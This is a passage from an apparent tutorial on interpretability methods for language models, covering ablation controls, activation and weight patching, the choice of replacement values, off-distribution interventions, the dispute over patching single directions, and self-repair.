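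The five heads Huang chose had a mean effect of 0.412 nats on the test examples, so removing one of them typically cut the probability of the right word by about a third. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974). Huang made only one such split. Both halves also came from the same generator, so this result shows only that the ranking holds for new examples of this exact kind, and a different style of copying could produce a different ranking.

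*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) is stricter, using one set of prompts to choose heads, another to calculate the values that replace their outputs, and a third to measure the effect. Each set has different names and sentence templates. If the same names appeared throughout, heads that respond to those particular names could pass the test.

### Comparing with random parts

Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so an effect of 0.412 nats means little until we compare it with the effect of removing other heads. Huang drew five heads at random 1,000 times. Their mean effect averaged 0.029 nats, and 90% of the draws fell between −0.033 and 0.113. None reached 0.412, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The draws needed no new measurements, because Huang had already measured every head and could average those results in different sets of five. But those results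 come from removing heads one at a time, and removing all five together could have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

This comparison supports the claim that the chosen heads matter more for copying than arbitrary heads do. For the comparison to be fair, the random parts have to match the chosen ones in number and size, so five random neurons would be a poor control for five heads.

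When a test zeroes individual weights, the control should match their magnitudes as well as their number, since zeroing a weight of 0.001 usually changes much less than zeroing a weight of 1. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sorts the weights of each matrix into ten groups by absolute value. If 12 of its 1,000 targeted weights are in one group of one matrix, the control also includes 12 untargeted weights from that group. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), zeroing the targeted weights sharply reduced harmful outputs, while a similar control left them almost unchanged.

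### Comparing with parts of the same layer

Four of Huang's five heads were in the first two layers. Everything later in the network depends on those layers, so changing any head there might have done similar damage. To check, Huang again ran 1,000 draws, each replacing every chosen head with an unchosen one from the same layer. The mean effect was 0.051 nats, and no draw reached 0.412. This rules out the layer as the explanation and supports a claim about these particular heads.

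A head can also stand out within its layer just because its output is large. *ObserverBench* (2026) therefore pairs each of its eight chosen heads with one from the same layer whose output is similar in size. On 256 new prompts, removing the chosen heads lowered the margin much more than removing the matched heads did.

### Comparing with an unrelated task

The model may still need these heads for every task. To claim that they are specific to copying, a researcher has to show that removing them hurts copying more than other tasks. Huang subtracted the effect on sums from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and averaged 0.011 for random ones, but 7.8% of the random draws had a difference at least as large as the chosen heads did (p = 0.078). Huang then committed to reporting the result of one repeat with 500 examples per task. In that repeat, removing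 the chosen heads still hurt copying more than removing random or same-layer heads, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. A real difference would normally become clearer with more data, so the evidence does not support the claim that these heads are specific to copying in GPT-2 small.

The same procedure gave a different result for DistilGPT2, a smaller relative. The chosen heads again had a larger effect than both sets of control heads, and this time the effect was also specific to copying (p = 0.001). Sums were a weak comparison task for both models because neither could do any of them, and a change in the log-probability of an answer is hard to interpret when the model has no working method for finding it. A task the model does well would be a better choice.

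Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that parts can pass a comparison with random parts but fail a comparison with parts chosen for another task. For each of six tasks in five models, they identified the attention heads and whole blocks of neurons that seemed most important and removed them. For most tasks, this lowered accuracy more than removing random parts of the same types and number. But removing the parts chosen for a different task lowered accuracy nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. When they chose individual neurons instead, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sets for all six tasks shared 17 parts, and 14 of these were whole blocks of neurons, which the model may well need for any task.

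### Comparing with a candidate that failed an earlier test

An elaborate procedure might change a behaviour by itself, whichever part it targets. One way to check is to apply it to a candidate that has already failed an earlier test, as Aamir and Bin Adil did in their study of capitulation. For each model, they took questions on which it sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, and calculated the average difference in residual stream activations between the two outcomes. They tested how well this direction predicted the outcome on held-out questions, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had decided in advance that a usable direction needed a score of at least 0.70.

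They then removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer and counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer on held-out questions.

| Model | Prediction score | Change in capitulation (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

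According to Aamir and Bin Adil, the lack of a clear effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B shows that the procedure doesn't just disturb models in some general way, so the fall in Qwen2.5-7B comes from removing something specific. This kind of control can support that claim, but the evidence here is fairly weak. The interval for the failed direction includes −4.8, so an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B is still possible. The failed direction also came from a different, much smaller model, and a failed or random direction in Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a closer comparison. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a fall of 4.8 points, but it also comes from another model.

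The edited and unedited runs also used the same software. This mattered because Llama-3.1-8B repeated itself endlessly in 13% of conversations when run with the tool that supports hooks, compared with under 1% in the ordinary software.

### Double dissociation

Suppose removing a set of neurons ruins a model's arithmetic but not its grammar. The neurons may be specific to arithmetic, or arithmetic may be more fragile, so that any damage would hurt it first. A double dissociation rules out the second explanation by finding another set of neurons whose removal ruins grammar but not arithmetic.

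If both tasks depend on a single resource, and having more of it never lowers either score, then the ablation that leaves less of the resource must harm both tasks at least as much as the other ablation does. It can't be worse for arithmetic and better for grammar. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a general version of this result. A double dissociation is therefore evidence that the two tasks depend on at least partly different things.

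In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task they selected the most important 0.1% of neurons, replaced those neurons' activations with values from a variant of the problem with a different answer, and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same area and 2.5% on tasks in other areas. Disrupting language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on the rest, and the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned correctly. Disrupting neurons for physical reasoning lowered accuracy by 16.0% within that area and 4.1% outside it, and the models reached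 wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) also found largely separate parts for language and arithmetic in five models.

A clear double dissociation doesn't prove that a network contains two self-contained modules. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes how neuropsychologists have long disputed this inference. In simulations, random damage to the same pathway of a network can impair one ability in some runs and a different ability in others. Looking for a consistent pattern across many tasks and ablations, as Han and colleagues did, is therefore safer than relying on a single double dissociation.

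The two scores must also be able to vary independently. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) wanted to test whether language models have separate abilities to read and write, as people do. A model passed the reading test if it gave the right word a higher probability than one wrong word, and it passed the writing test if the right word was its top choice. The top choice always has a higher probability than any other word, so no model could pass the writing test and fail the reading test. Both scores also depended on the probability of the same word, so they tended to rise and fall together whatever the model was doing. After two redesigns failed to fix this, Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim that the two abilities were linked.

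## Changing activations or changing weights

Ablating a head removes everything it contributes, so a fall in performance doesn't show which information mattered. Activation patching instead replaces the head's output with its output on a second, similar input. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, any effect comes from what the head computes about that difference.

Zhang and Nanda describe the standard experiment with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" (original) and "The Colosseum is in" (altered):

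1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and record the scores.
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but replace one part's activation with the stored one.

The margin here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", and the effect of the patch is

restoration = (patched margin − altered margin) ÷ (original margin − altered margin)

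A value of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and 1 means it fully restored the original margin. If the margin is 3 on the original prompt, −5 on the altered one and −3 after the patch, the restoration is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The researcher then repeats step 3 for every other head or layer.

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the parts of the network that distinguish the two people, but not a part that represents that the answer should be a country, because that part has the same value in both runs.

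### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

A researcher can also run the experiment in reverse, putting activations from the altered run into the original run to see which ones break the behaviour. This tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, while restoring the behaviour in the altered run tests whether a part is sufficient.

The two directions can give different answers. In the small network, for example, the original input (1.5, 1) gives a = 1, b = 1 and a margin of 1, while the altered input (0.5, 3) gives a = 0, b = 3 and a margin of −3.

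| Neuron patched | Margin in the altered run | Margin in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 (B) | 1 (A) |
| a | −1 (B) | −1 (B) |
| b | −1 (B) | −1 (B) |

Answer A requires both a high a and a low b, so either patch alone breaks it, but neither alone restores it. A researcher who only tried to restore the answer would miss both neurons, although each patch moves the margin halfway toward restoring it.

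Now suppose the network has the twin of neuron a described earlier, and the altered input is (0.5, 1). Restoring one twin raises the altered margin from −1 to 1, so the answer becomes A. Putting one twin's altered value, zero, into the original run is the same as removing that twin, so the answer stays A. Only the restoring experiment finds the neurons here. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two cases to AND and OR gates. In a transformer, an AND can occur when one head depends on an earlier one, and an OR when two heads do the same job.

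A successful restoration can also make a late part seem responsible for what earlier parts did. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring back "Prize" because that activation already reflects what the head did, but the head is still necessary when the model runs normally.

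### When a weight edit and an activation edit are the same

An activation patch affects one run, and the researcher can limit it to one position in the text, whereas a weight edit affects every input and every position. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the model uses the same edited neuron 1,000 times in one forward pass, and again for each token it generates. An activation edit can therefore match a weight edit only if the researcher makes it at every position.

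Some pairs of edits do match exactly. Suppose a layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors w_j, each multiplied by an activation z_j:

y = z_1·w_1 + z_2·w_2 + …

Setting the vector w_j to zero removes the same term as setting z_j to zero on every input. For example, setting u1 = 0 in the small network gives the same margin on every input as setting a = 0.

The same holds for a whole head. One edit in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) zeroes columns 1536 to 1791 of the output projection in layer 15 of a small language model. Those 256 columns multiply the 256 numbers from head 6, so the edit removes that head's contribution. Another edit subtracts a vector u from column 507 of the output matrix of a block of neurons. For any input, this subtracts u multiplied by the activation of neuron 507 from the block's output. Wang and Veitch point out that all rank-one changes work this way.

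A researcher can also remove a direction instead of a neuron or head. Let r be a vector of length 1, and let a layer's output be y = Wx. The amount of r in the output is the number r·y, so subtracting r(r·y) removes that direction. Replacing the matrix W with (I − r·rᵀ)W does the same thing, because

(I − r·rᵀ)Wx = y − r(r·y)

For r = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (2, 1), r·y is 2 and the new output is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. If the layer also adds a constant vector (a bias), the researcher must remove r from that as well. Other layers can still add r to the residual stream unless the researcher edits them too.

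Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two versions agree at every later point in the network. The activations that enter W come from earlier computations, which the edit does not change, and everything after W receives the same numbers in both versions. In five small transformers, the margins from the two versions differed by at most 0.000008, which is rounding error, while typical margins were between 3.9 and 8.5. When Khemais estimated the direction from different data for the activation version, the gap rose to as much as 6.6. Researchers comparing the two versions therefore have to use exactly the same direction in both.

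### When no weight edit can reproduce a patch

No single weight edit can reproduce every patch that brings in a value from another input, because that value depends on an input the edited network never receives. At (0.5, 1), patching in a = 1 from (1.5, 1) gives a margin of 1, and patching in a = 2 from (2.5, 1) gives a margin of 3. A network with fixed weights has only one margin at (0.5, 1), so it can't match both.

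A weight edit can imitate an activation change at one input. Raising w1 to 3 makes a equal to 1 at (0.5, 1), but it also raises a from 1 to 4 at (1.5, 1). If the activation is replaced with a constant, such as zero or an average, a weight edit can reproduce the change at every input. To fix z_j at a constant c, the researcher adds c·w_j to the layer's bias and then sets w_j to zero.

Weight changes and activation changes resemble each other more closely when both are small. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in the blocks of neurons that most current language models use. If both changes are small enough to ignore their squares and products, changing a block's input affects the output through the same terms as changing its input weights. Changing the block's output weights adds a further term, which only an activation change made after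 the block can match.

Changing a weight and changing an activation can have different effects. Suppose a layer adds ReLU(x) to a stream that contains x. The result is 2 when x = 1 and −1 when x = −1. Doubling the layer's output weight gives 3 and −1, while doubling the stream after the layer gives 4 and −2. Changing the output weight can't affect the result for x = −1, because the neuron is inactive there, whereas scaling the stream changes both results. Even so, Adila and colleagues came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning by training only a change to the stream after each layer, so different edits can produce similar behaviour.

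### Carrying information and being needed

Patching and ablation can also disagree about which parts matter, and Khemais gives the exact reason. The theory treats the margin as a sum of contributions from different parts, as with u1·a and u2·b in the small network. Let c(x) be one part's contribution on input x. If the researcher runs the network on input B:

- patching in the part's value from input A changes the margin by c(A) − c(B)
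- ablating the part changes the margin by −c(B)

Patching measures how much the part's contribution differs between the two inputs, which shows how much information the part carries about which input the network received. Ablation measures how much the part contributes on input B, which shows whether the decision on that input depends on it. Khemais proves that neither number limits the size of the other.

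For example, suppose two parts each contribute 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and nothing else affects the margin. The margin is then 2 on A and −1 on B. Patching either part on input B raises the margin to 0.5 and flips the decision. Ablating either part only raises it to −0.5, so the decision stays the same. A researcher would conclude from patching alone that each part controls the decision, and from ablation alone that neither matters.

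Ablation can also change an answer when patching does not. At (0.7, 1) in the small network, a is 0.2 and b is 1, so the margin is −0.6 and the answer is B. Patching in b from (1.5, 1) changes nothing, because b is 1 there too. Ablating b raises the margin to 0.4 and changes the answer to A. The answer at (0.7, 1) depends on b, but b does not distinguish the two inputs.

Khemais found the first kind of disagreement in a small trained transformer. The network read a few key-value pairs of symbols and then had to give the value for one of the keys. A marker showed whether that key appeared as itself or in a fixed code that the network had to undo. Patching the output of the first layer's neurons between the two formats flipped the answer in 85% of cases. But when Khemais ablated the weights that produce that output, the network still answered 57% of the coded questions correctly. Nearly all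 of its errors came from reading the coded symbol as if it were the key, so the ablation had damaged the decoding but left the lookup intact.

The theory also covers ablations that remove several parts at once. If an ablation removes everything that distinguishes the two formats, the network must treat both the same way and get one of them wrong. Which one it gets wrong can depend on what the researcher removed. In another of the small transformers, ablating one head made the network decode 93% of the plain keys, which needed no decoding. When Khemais also ablated the neurons in the same layer, the network answered 99.7% of the plain questions correctly but read 97.7% of the coded keys literally. The larger ablation had removed both what separated the two margins and something that pushed them in the same direction.

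These calculations assume that removing one part leaves the other contributions unchanged, but in a real transformer, ablating a head changes what later neurons receive. Khemais measured this interaction for 39 combinations of parts in the five networks. The larger the interaction, the less often the theory correctly predicted the edited network's answers (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cutoff that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed on the full 39.

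Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for the same disagreement in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five pairs of sentences like the one about John and Mary. For each pair, a search chose six heads or blocks of neurons whose patched values best restored the answer. Patching these parts restored 67% to 100% of the margin, and the effect of zeroing them differed from this by 22 to 85 percentage points. On one pair, patching restored the whole margin, yet zeroing all six parts left 76% of the difference between the two sentences' margins. Those parts carried enough information to reverse the answer, but the model still mostly distinguished the sentences without them. The result shows that the disagreement occurs in an ordinary language model, but five pairs and one ablation method are too few to show how common it is.

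### Transplanting weights from a second model

A patched activation contains the results of earlier computations, so activation patching can't show which weights produced them. Suppose a network computes h1 = w·x and then h2 = h1, and training changes w from 0 to 1. Patching h2 from the trained network into the base network fully restores the trained output, even though the second step is identical in both. Transplanting w also restores the trained output, but transplanting the second step's weights has no effect.

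In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models. They compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. Their tasks came from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas.

Following an instruction affects a whole answer, so the margin between two tokens is a poor measure of it. Sun and colleagues used a direction in the residual stream instead:

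1. They ran the instruction-tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it. The average difference in the stream, at one layer and position, gave a direction v.
2. They calculated v for each layer and added it to the base model's stream. They kept the layer at which this best restored the behaviour.
3. They measured the similarity between v and the stream at that place, in both models and on the same prompt.
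4. They copied one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, measured the similarity again, and repeated this for other components.

The score for a component is the average over prompts of

restoration = (similarity after the transplant − base similarity) ÷ (tuned similarity − base similarity)

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.3 after transplanting a component, that component restores 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25% of the difference.

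For a neuron, they transplanted all its weights. In these models, a neuron has two sets of input weights, whose results it multiplies together, and one set of output weights. For a head, they transplanted its output weights and the weights that form its queries, which help determine which tokens it attends to. They left out the key and value weights because several heads share them in many current models, so transplanting them would also change other heads. As a result, a head whose keys or values changed during training may score too low.

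For comparison, Sun and colleagues also patched activations from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompts. On the capital-letters task, heads in the middle layers scored highest under activation patching, while neurons in early layers scored highest under weight patching. They conclude that the early neurons signal that an instruction is present, and the middle heads collect that signal and pass it on. In the tuned model, those heads also attended more to the words of the instruction than random heads did.

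Ablation and restoration gave similar evidence. Removing a few of the heads that activation patching had ranked highest badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons that weight patching had ranked highest did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. No single one of these neurons accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small group of them could make it collapse suddenly.

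Sun and colleagues then checked whether the early neurons feed the middle heads. They took the 20 heads activation patching had ranked highest, used gradients to trace which neurons fed each head, and compared these neurons with the ones weight patching had found. The table gives the average overlap on six tasks.

| Model | Best-matching head | Average of top 5 heads | Average of all 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
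| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2% | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 49.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3% | 50.5% | 36.5% |

The overlap was higher on the capital-letters task, averaging 50.7% over all 20 heads in the smallest model. This supports the proposed link, but both methods score a neuron by how its weights changed in training and how that change affects the same direction v. Some overlap is therefore expected even without a special connection to those heads.

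### The cost of testing every component

Transplanting each neuron separately is very slow, so Sun and colleagues also estimated each score from gradients, by multiplying the difference in each weight by the sensitivity of the similarity to that weight. They compared the two methods' 20 highest-ranked heads and 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, again averaging over six tasks.

| Model | Components | Time for exact test (seconds) | Time for estimate (seconds) | Overlap at the top |
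|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Heads | 385 | 4.0 | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Heads | 1,100 | 4.6 | 67.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | Heads | 3,097 | 15.5 | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Neurons | 90,830 | 5.9 | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons | 484,704 | 5.2 | 53.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | Neurons | 1,766,161 | 28.0 | 49.0% |

For the neurons of the largest model, the estimate cuts computing time from about 20 days to half a minute, but it misses about half of the top 1,000. Sun and colleagues use the estimate to shortlist components, then test those exactly. The exact tests can remove false candidates but can't recover neurons left off the shortlist.

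The chosen weights have a large effect together. When Sun and colleagues transplanted only the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models, those models recovered a substantial part of the tuned models' performance. Components chosen by weight patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching.

### What the transplants can locate

Weight patching needs two models with the same architecture, and it finds only differences between them, so it can miss neurons that a model needs to follow an instruction. Suppose the base model already has neurons that recognise capital letters, and instruction tuning doesn't change their weights. Transplanting these neurons changes nothing, so they score zero even if the model can't follow the instruction without them.

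The result also depends on the direction v. Sun and colleagues used only six IFEval tasks because the directions for the others were too weak to be reliable. A component can also affect the behaviour without changing the stream's similarity to v, especially if it comes after the layer where they measure that similarity. They tested those later components separately by measuring how close the model's next-token probabilities came to the tuned model's. Removing or restoring late neurons had a large effect, but restoring late heads had little effect.

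A transplant of this kind acts at every position in the text, so it doesn't show where in a sentence the new weights matter. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) solved this by using the tuned model's weights at some positions and the base model's weights at the rest. They trained four language models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films, then gave each model a sentence that named one actor and left out the other. They counted an answer as correct if the missing name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

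Using the tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer gave nearly the full performance of the tuned model, while using them everywhere else gave almost none of it. For some models and sentences, either place alone was enough. The model could add the new fact while reading the first name, or retrieve it just before answering.

Nief and colleagues tested which weights retrieve the fact at the last token by transplanting weights into a model that had learned the same kind of sentence but not the facts in the order the test required. In Gemma and Llama 3, transplanting the attention output matrices and the neurons in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. Patching the residual stream at that token could not have separated these weights from earlier ones, because it would also have overwritten the information the model had already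 gathered there.

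## Choosing the replacement value, and how the rest of the network responds

An ablation always replaces one value with another, and the new value also affects later layers. Suppose neuron a in the small network has the values 0, 0.2, 1 and 1.6 on four inputs, which average 0.7. At (1.5, 1), setting a to zero changes the answer from A to B, as before, but setting it to the average keeps the answer at A, with a margin of 0.4. Using its value from another of the four inputs gives a margin between −1 and 2.2. The experimenter's choice of replacement value therefore partly determines whether the answer seems to depend on neuron a.

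### What each replacement measures

| Replacement | New value of the part | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the part adds nothing at all? |
| Average | Its mean over many inputs | What does its variation between inputs contribute? |
| Random other input (resampling) | Its value on an input drawn at random | Does its value have to fit the current input? |
| Matched input | Its value on an input that differs in one respect | Does the model use what the part computes about that difference? |
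| Added noise | Its own value plus random numbers | How precise does the value have to be? |
| Optimal constant | The constant that harms performance least | How well can the model do with no information from the part? |
| Graded scaling | A mixture of its own value and a replacement | How does the effect grow as the part fades? |

Zero is a natural value for a ReLU neuron, which is often inactive, but many parts never produce values close to it. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every input, later layers were trained with that vector present, and zeroing the head removes it along with any information about the input. Replacing the head's output with its average keeps the constant vector. An average can still be unnatural, since a unit that is 0 for one kind of input and 4 for another averages 2, which it may never produce. A value taken from another input is one the part does produce,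 but it carries information about the wrong input. The effect also depends on which input the researcher draws, so measuring it takes many draws. Noise destroys only some of the information, and how much depends on the size of the noise.

Graded scaling sets the value to α × (own value) + (1 − α) × (replacement), where α runs from 1 down to 0. Scaling neuron a towards zero at (1.5, 1) gives a margin of 2α − 1, so the answer changes once α falls below 0.5. A full ablation would show only the results at α = 1 and α = 0.

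Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the new value itself causes, either by making the model treat the input as a different one or by conflicting with what the other parts indicate. A researcher who wants to know how important a part is usually wants to measure deletion alone.

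Their solution is optimal ablation, which holds the part at the constant value that keeps the model's outputs on the task as close as possible to the original ones. Any constant removes all the part's information about the current input, so any extra damage from a worse constant must be spoofing. Resampling amounts to drawing constants at random, so its average damage is never less than the damage from the best constant. There is no formula for that constant, so Li and Janson start from the part's average value and improve it by gradient descent.

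The methods were compared on each head and block of neurons in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. The matched inputs were the same sentences with the names replaced by other names chosen at random.

| Replacement | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of this method's damage (median part) | Rank correlation with the matched input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
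| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average over matched inputs | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched input | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median part, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing therefore came from using zero as the replacement value. Zeroing also produced a quite different ranking of the parts than the matched input did, so the choice of replacement value affects both which parts look important and how important they look.

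The optimal constant depends on the inputs used to find it. If every test input to the small network has the answer A, fixing neuron a at a large constant keeps all the answers right, and the neuron seems unnecessary. Adding inputs with the answer B shows that this is a mistake, because the same constant changes many of those answers to A.

### Values the network never produces

Even a replacement taken from a real input can create an unnatural combination. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their joint values always lie within a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching neurons one at a time will eventually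 produce such combinations unless the natural values fill a box whose sides line up with the neurons. They also found that, for each of three common kinds of intervention on language models, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons' values, changing (1, 1) to (2, 0) makes no difference later in the network, even if (2, 0) never occurs naturally. But the change would matter for a claim about what each neuron contributes to the sum. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural value does harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

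The harmful cases are those where the unnatural value activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, h1 to h4, that feed three neurons:

- n1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
- n2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- n3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The answer is A if the sum of the three neurons is above zero, and B otherwise. Class A inputs give the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Neuron n3 is zero in all four cases, so the network recognises class A with n1 and n2 alone.

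A common way to push an activation from B to A is to add the difference between the two class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer becomes A, which seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis about how the network recognises class A. But n1 and n2 are both zero, and the whole score comes from n3, a neuron that no natural input activates. Using an average as the replacement is no safer in this network, because the average of the two class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives a score of zero and the answer B.

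An unnatural value can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the patched network still answers A in most contexts. But it switches to a third class when another input is between 0.75 and 1, where that input would never naturally cause this answer. A test without such contexts would miss the change.

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn what to patch, such as distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction in a layer's activations along which patching changes the answers as expected. They add a second goal to the search, which is to keep the patched activation close to the average of natural activations that have the properties the patch is supposed to produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this goal a small weight made the patched activations more natural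 without making the patches less accurate. In a small artificial task, adding the goal cut a measure of the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions the search found also worked better on classes left out of it.

This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because even a small departure can activate an unused pathway, and the method doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. An ordinary ablation or patch involves no direction to learn, but a researcher can check whether it activates neurons that were silent on all the natural inputs. In the example above, this check would reveal n3.

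### The dispute over patching a single direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that DAS can find a direction that controls an answer even though the model doesn't use it. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher changes only the amount of v in the activation:

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

where h is the activation in the current run and h′ the one from the other run.

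The paper's example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2·h2 + h3. The output ignores h1. Unit h2 could affect the output but is always zero, so only h3 determines the result. When x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching from x = 5 along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h3. Along the patched direction, the two inputs differ only because of h1, which has no effect on the output, but the patch turns part of that difference into a change in h2, which does.

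A block of neurons in a transformer has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write into a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the block's output. The team ran DAS on layer 8, on the sentences about John and Mary, to find a direction for the order of the two names. Patching that direction among the neurons lowered the margin by 46.7% on average. But when they patched all the neurons of the block at once, the margin rose by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore, and the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with an effect of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the average margin changes sign.)

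The same mechanism might explain why Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact works about as well in layers that don't seem to carry it as in layers that do. A patch along one direction corresponds approximately to a rank-one weight edit, so an edit could also work by activating a pathway the model had not been using.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how information is spread over many neurons, and that a good method should find them. They also argue that the test fails on the copying network. The direction h3 is (0, 0, 1), which splits into a part that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that it reads, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching from x = 5 into x = 1 using only the second part moves the output to 1.8 instead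 of 5, so h3 would count as an illusion even though it does all the copying.

This calculation assumes that we don't rescale the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. The same is true for the direction between h1 and h2, because the output of a one-output network depends on only one direction, so the test can't separate the two cases in this network. The original paper calls the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden units would exchange their roles.

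The evidence from GPT-2 is more useful. Wu and colleagues point out that patching the direction among the neurons changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in the margin can also be trivial. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the margin halves but the answer stays the same. The original team argues that several parts often contribute to the same task, so patching three parts together could reverse the answer even if patching each one alone removes only half the margin. In a second experiment, the original team fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may work only for that pair, and that a fair test would fit the direction to many examples and test it on new ones.

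When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they obtained nearly the same numbers and also concluded that these neurons carry hardly any information about the order of the names. The disagreement is therefore mostly about interpretation. As with weight edits, a successful patch doesn't show that the unedited model relies on the patched location. Patching the whole block is an easy way to check. If this has no effect but patching one direction inside the block has a large effect, the model probably doesn't rely on that direction.

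### Self-repair

Sometimes a replacement does less damage than expected because later parts of the network change their behaviour too. Researchers first noticed this self-repair in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name in sentences about John and Mary, other heads began copying it instead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a whole attention layer made another layer compensate. Dropout randomly zeroes parts of a network during training, which might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts, but the compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout.

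Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the score of the right next token. Then they replaced that output with one from unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

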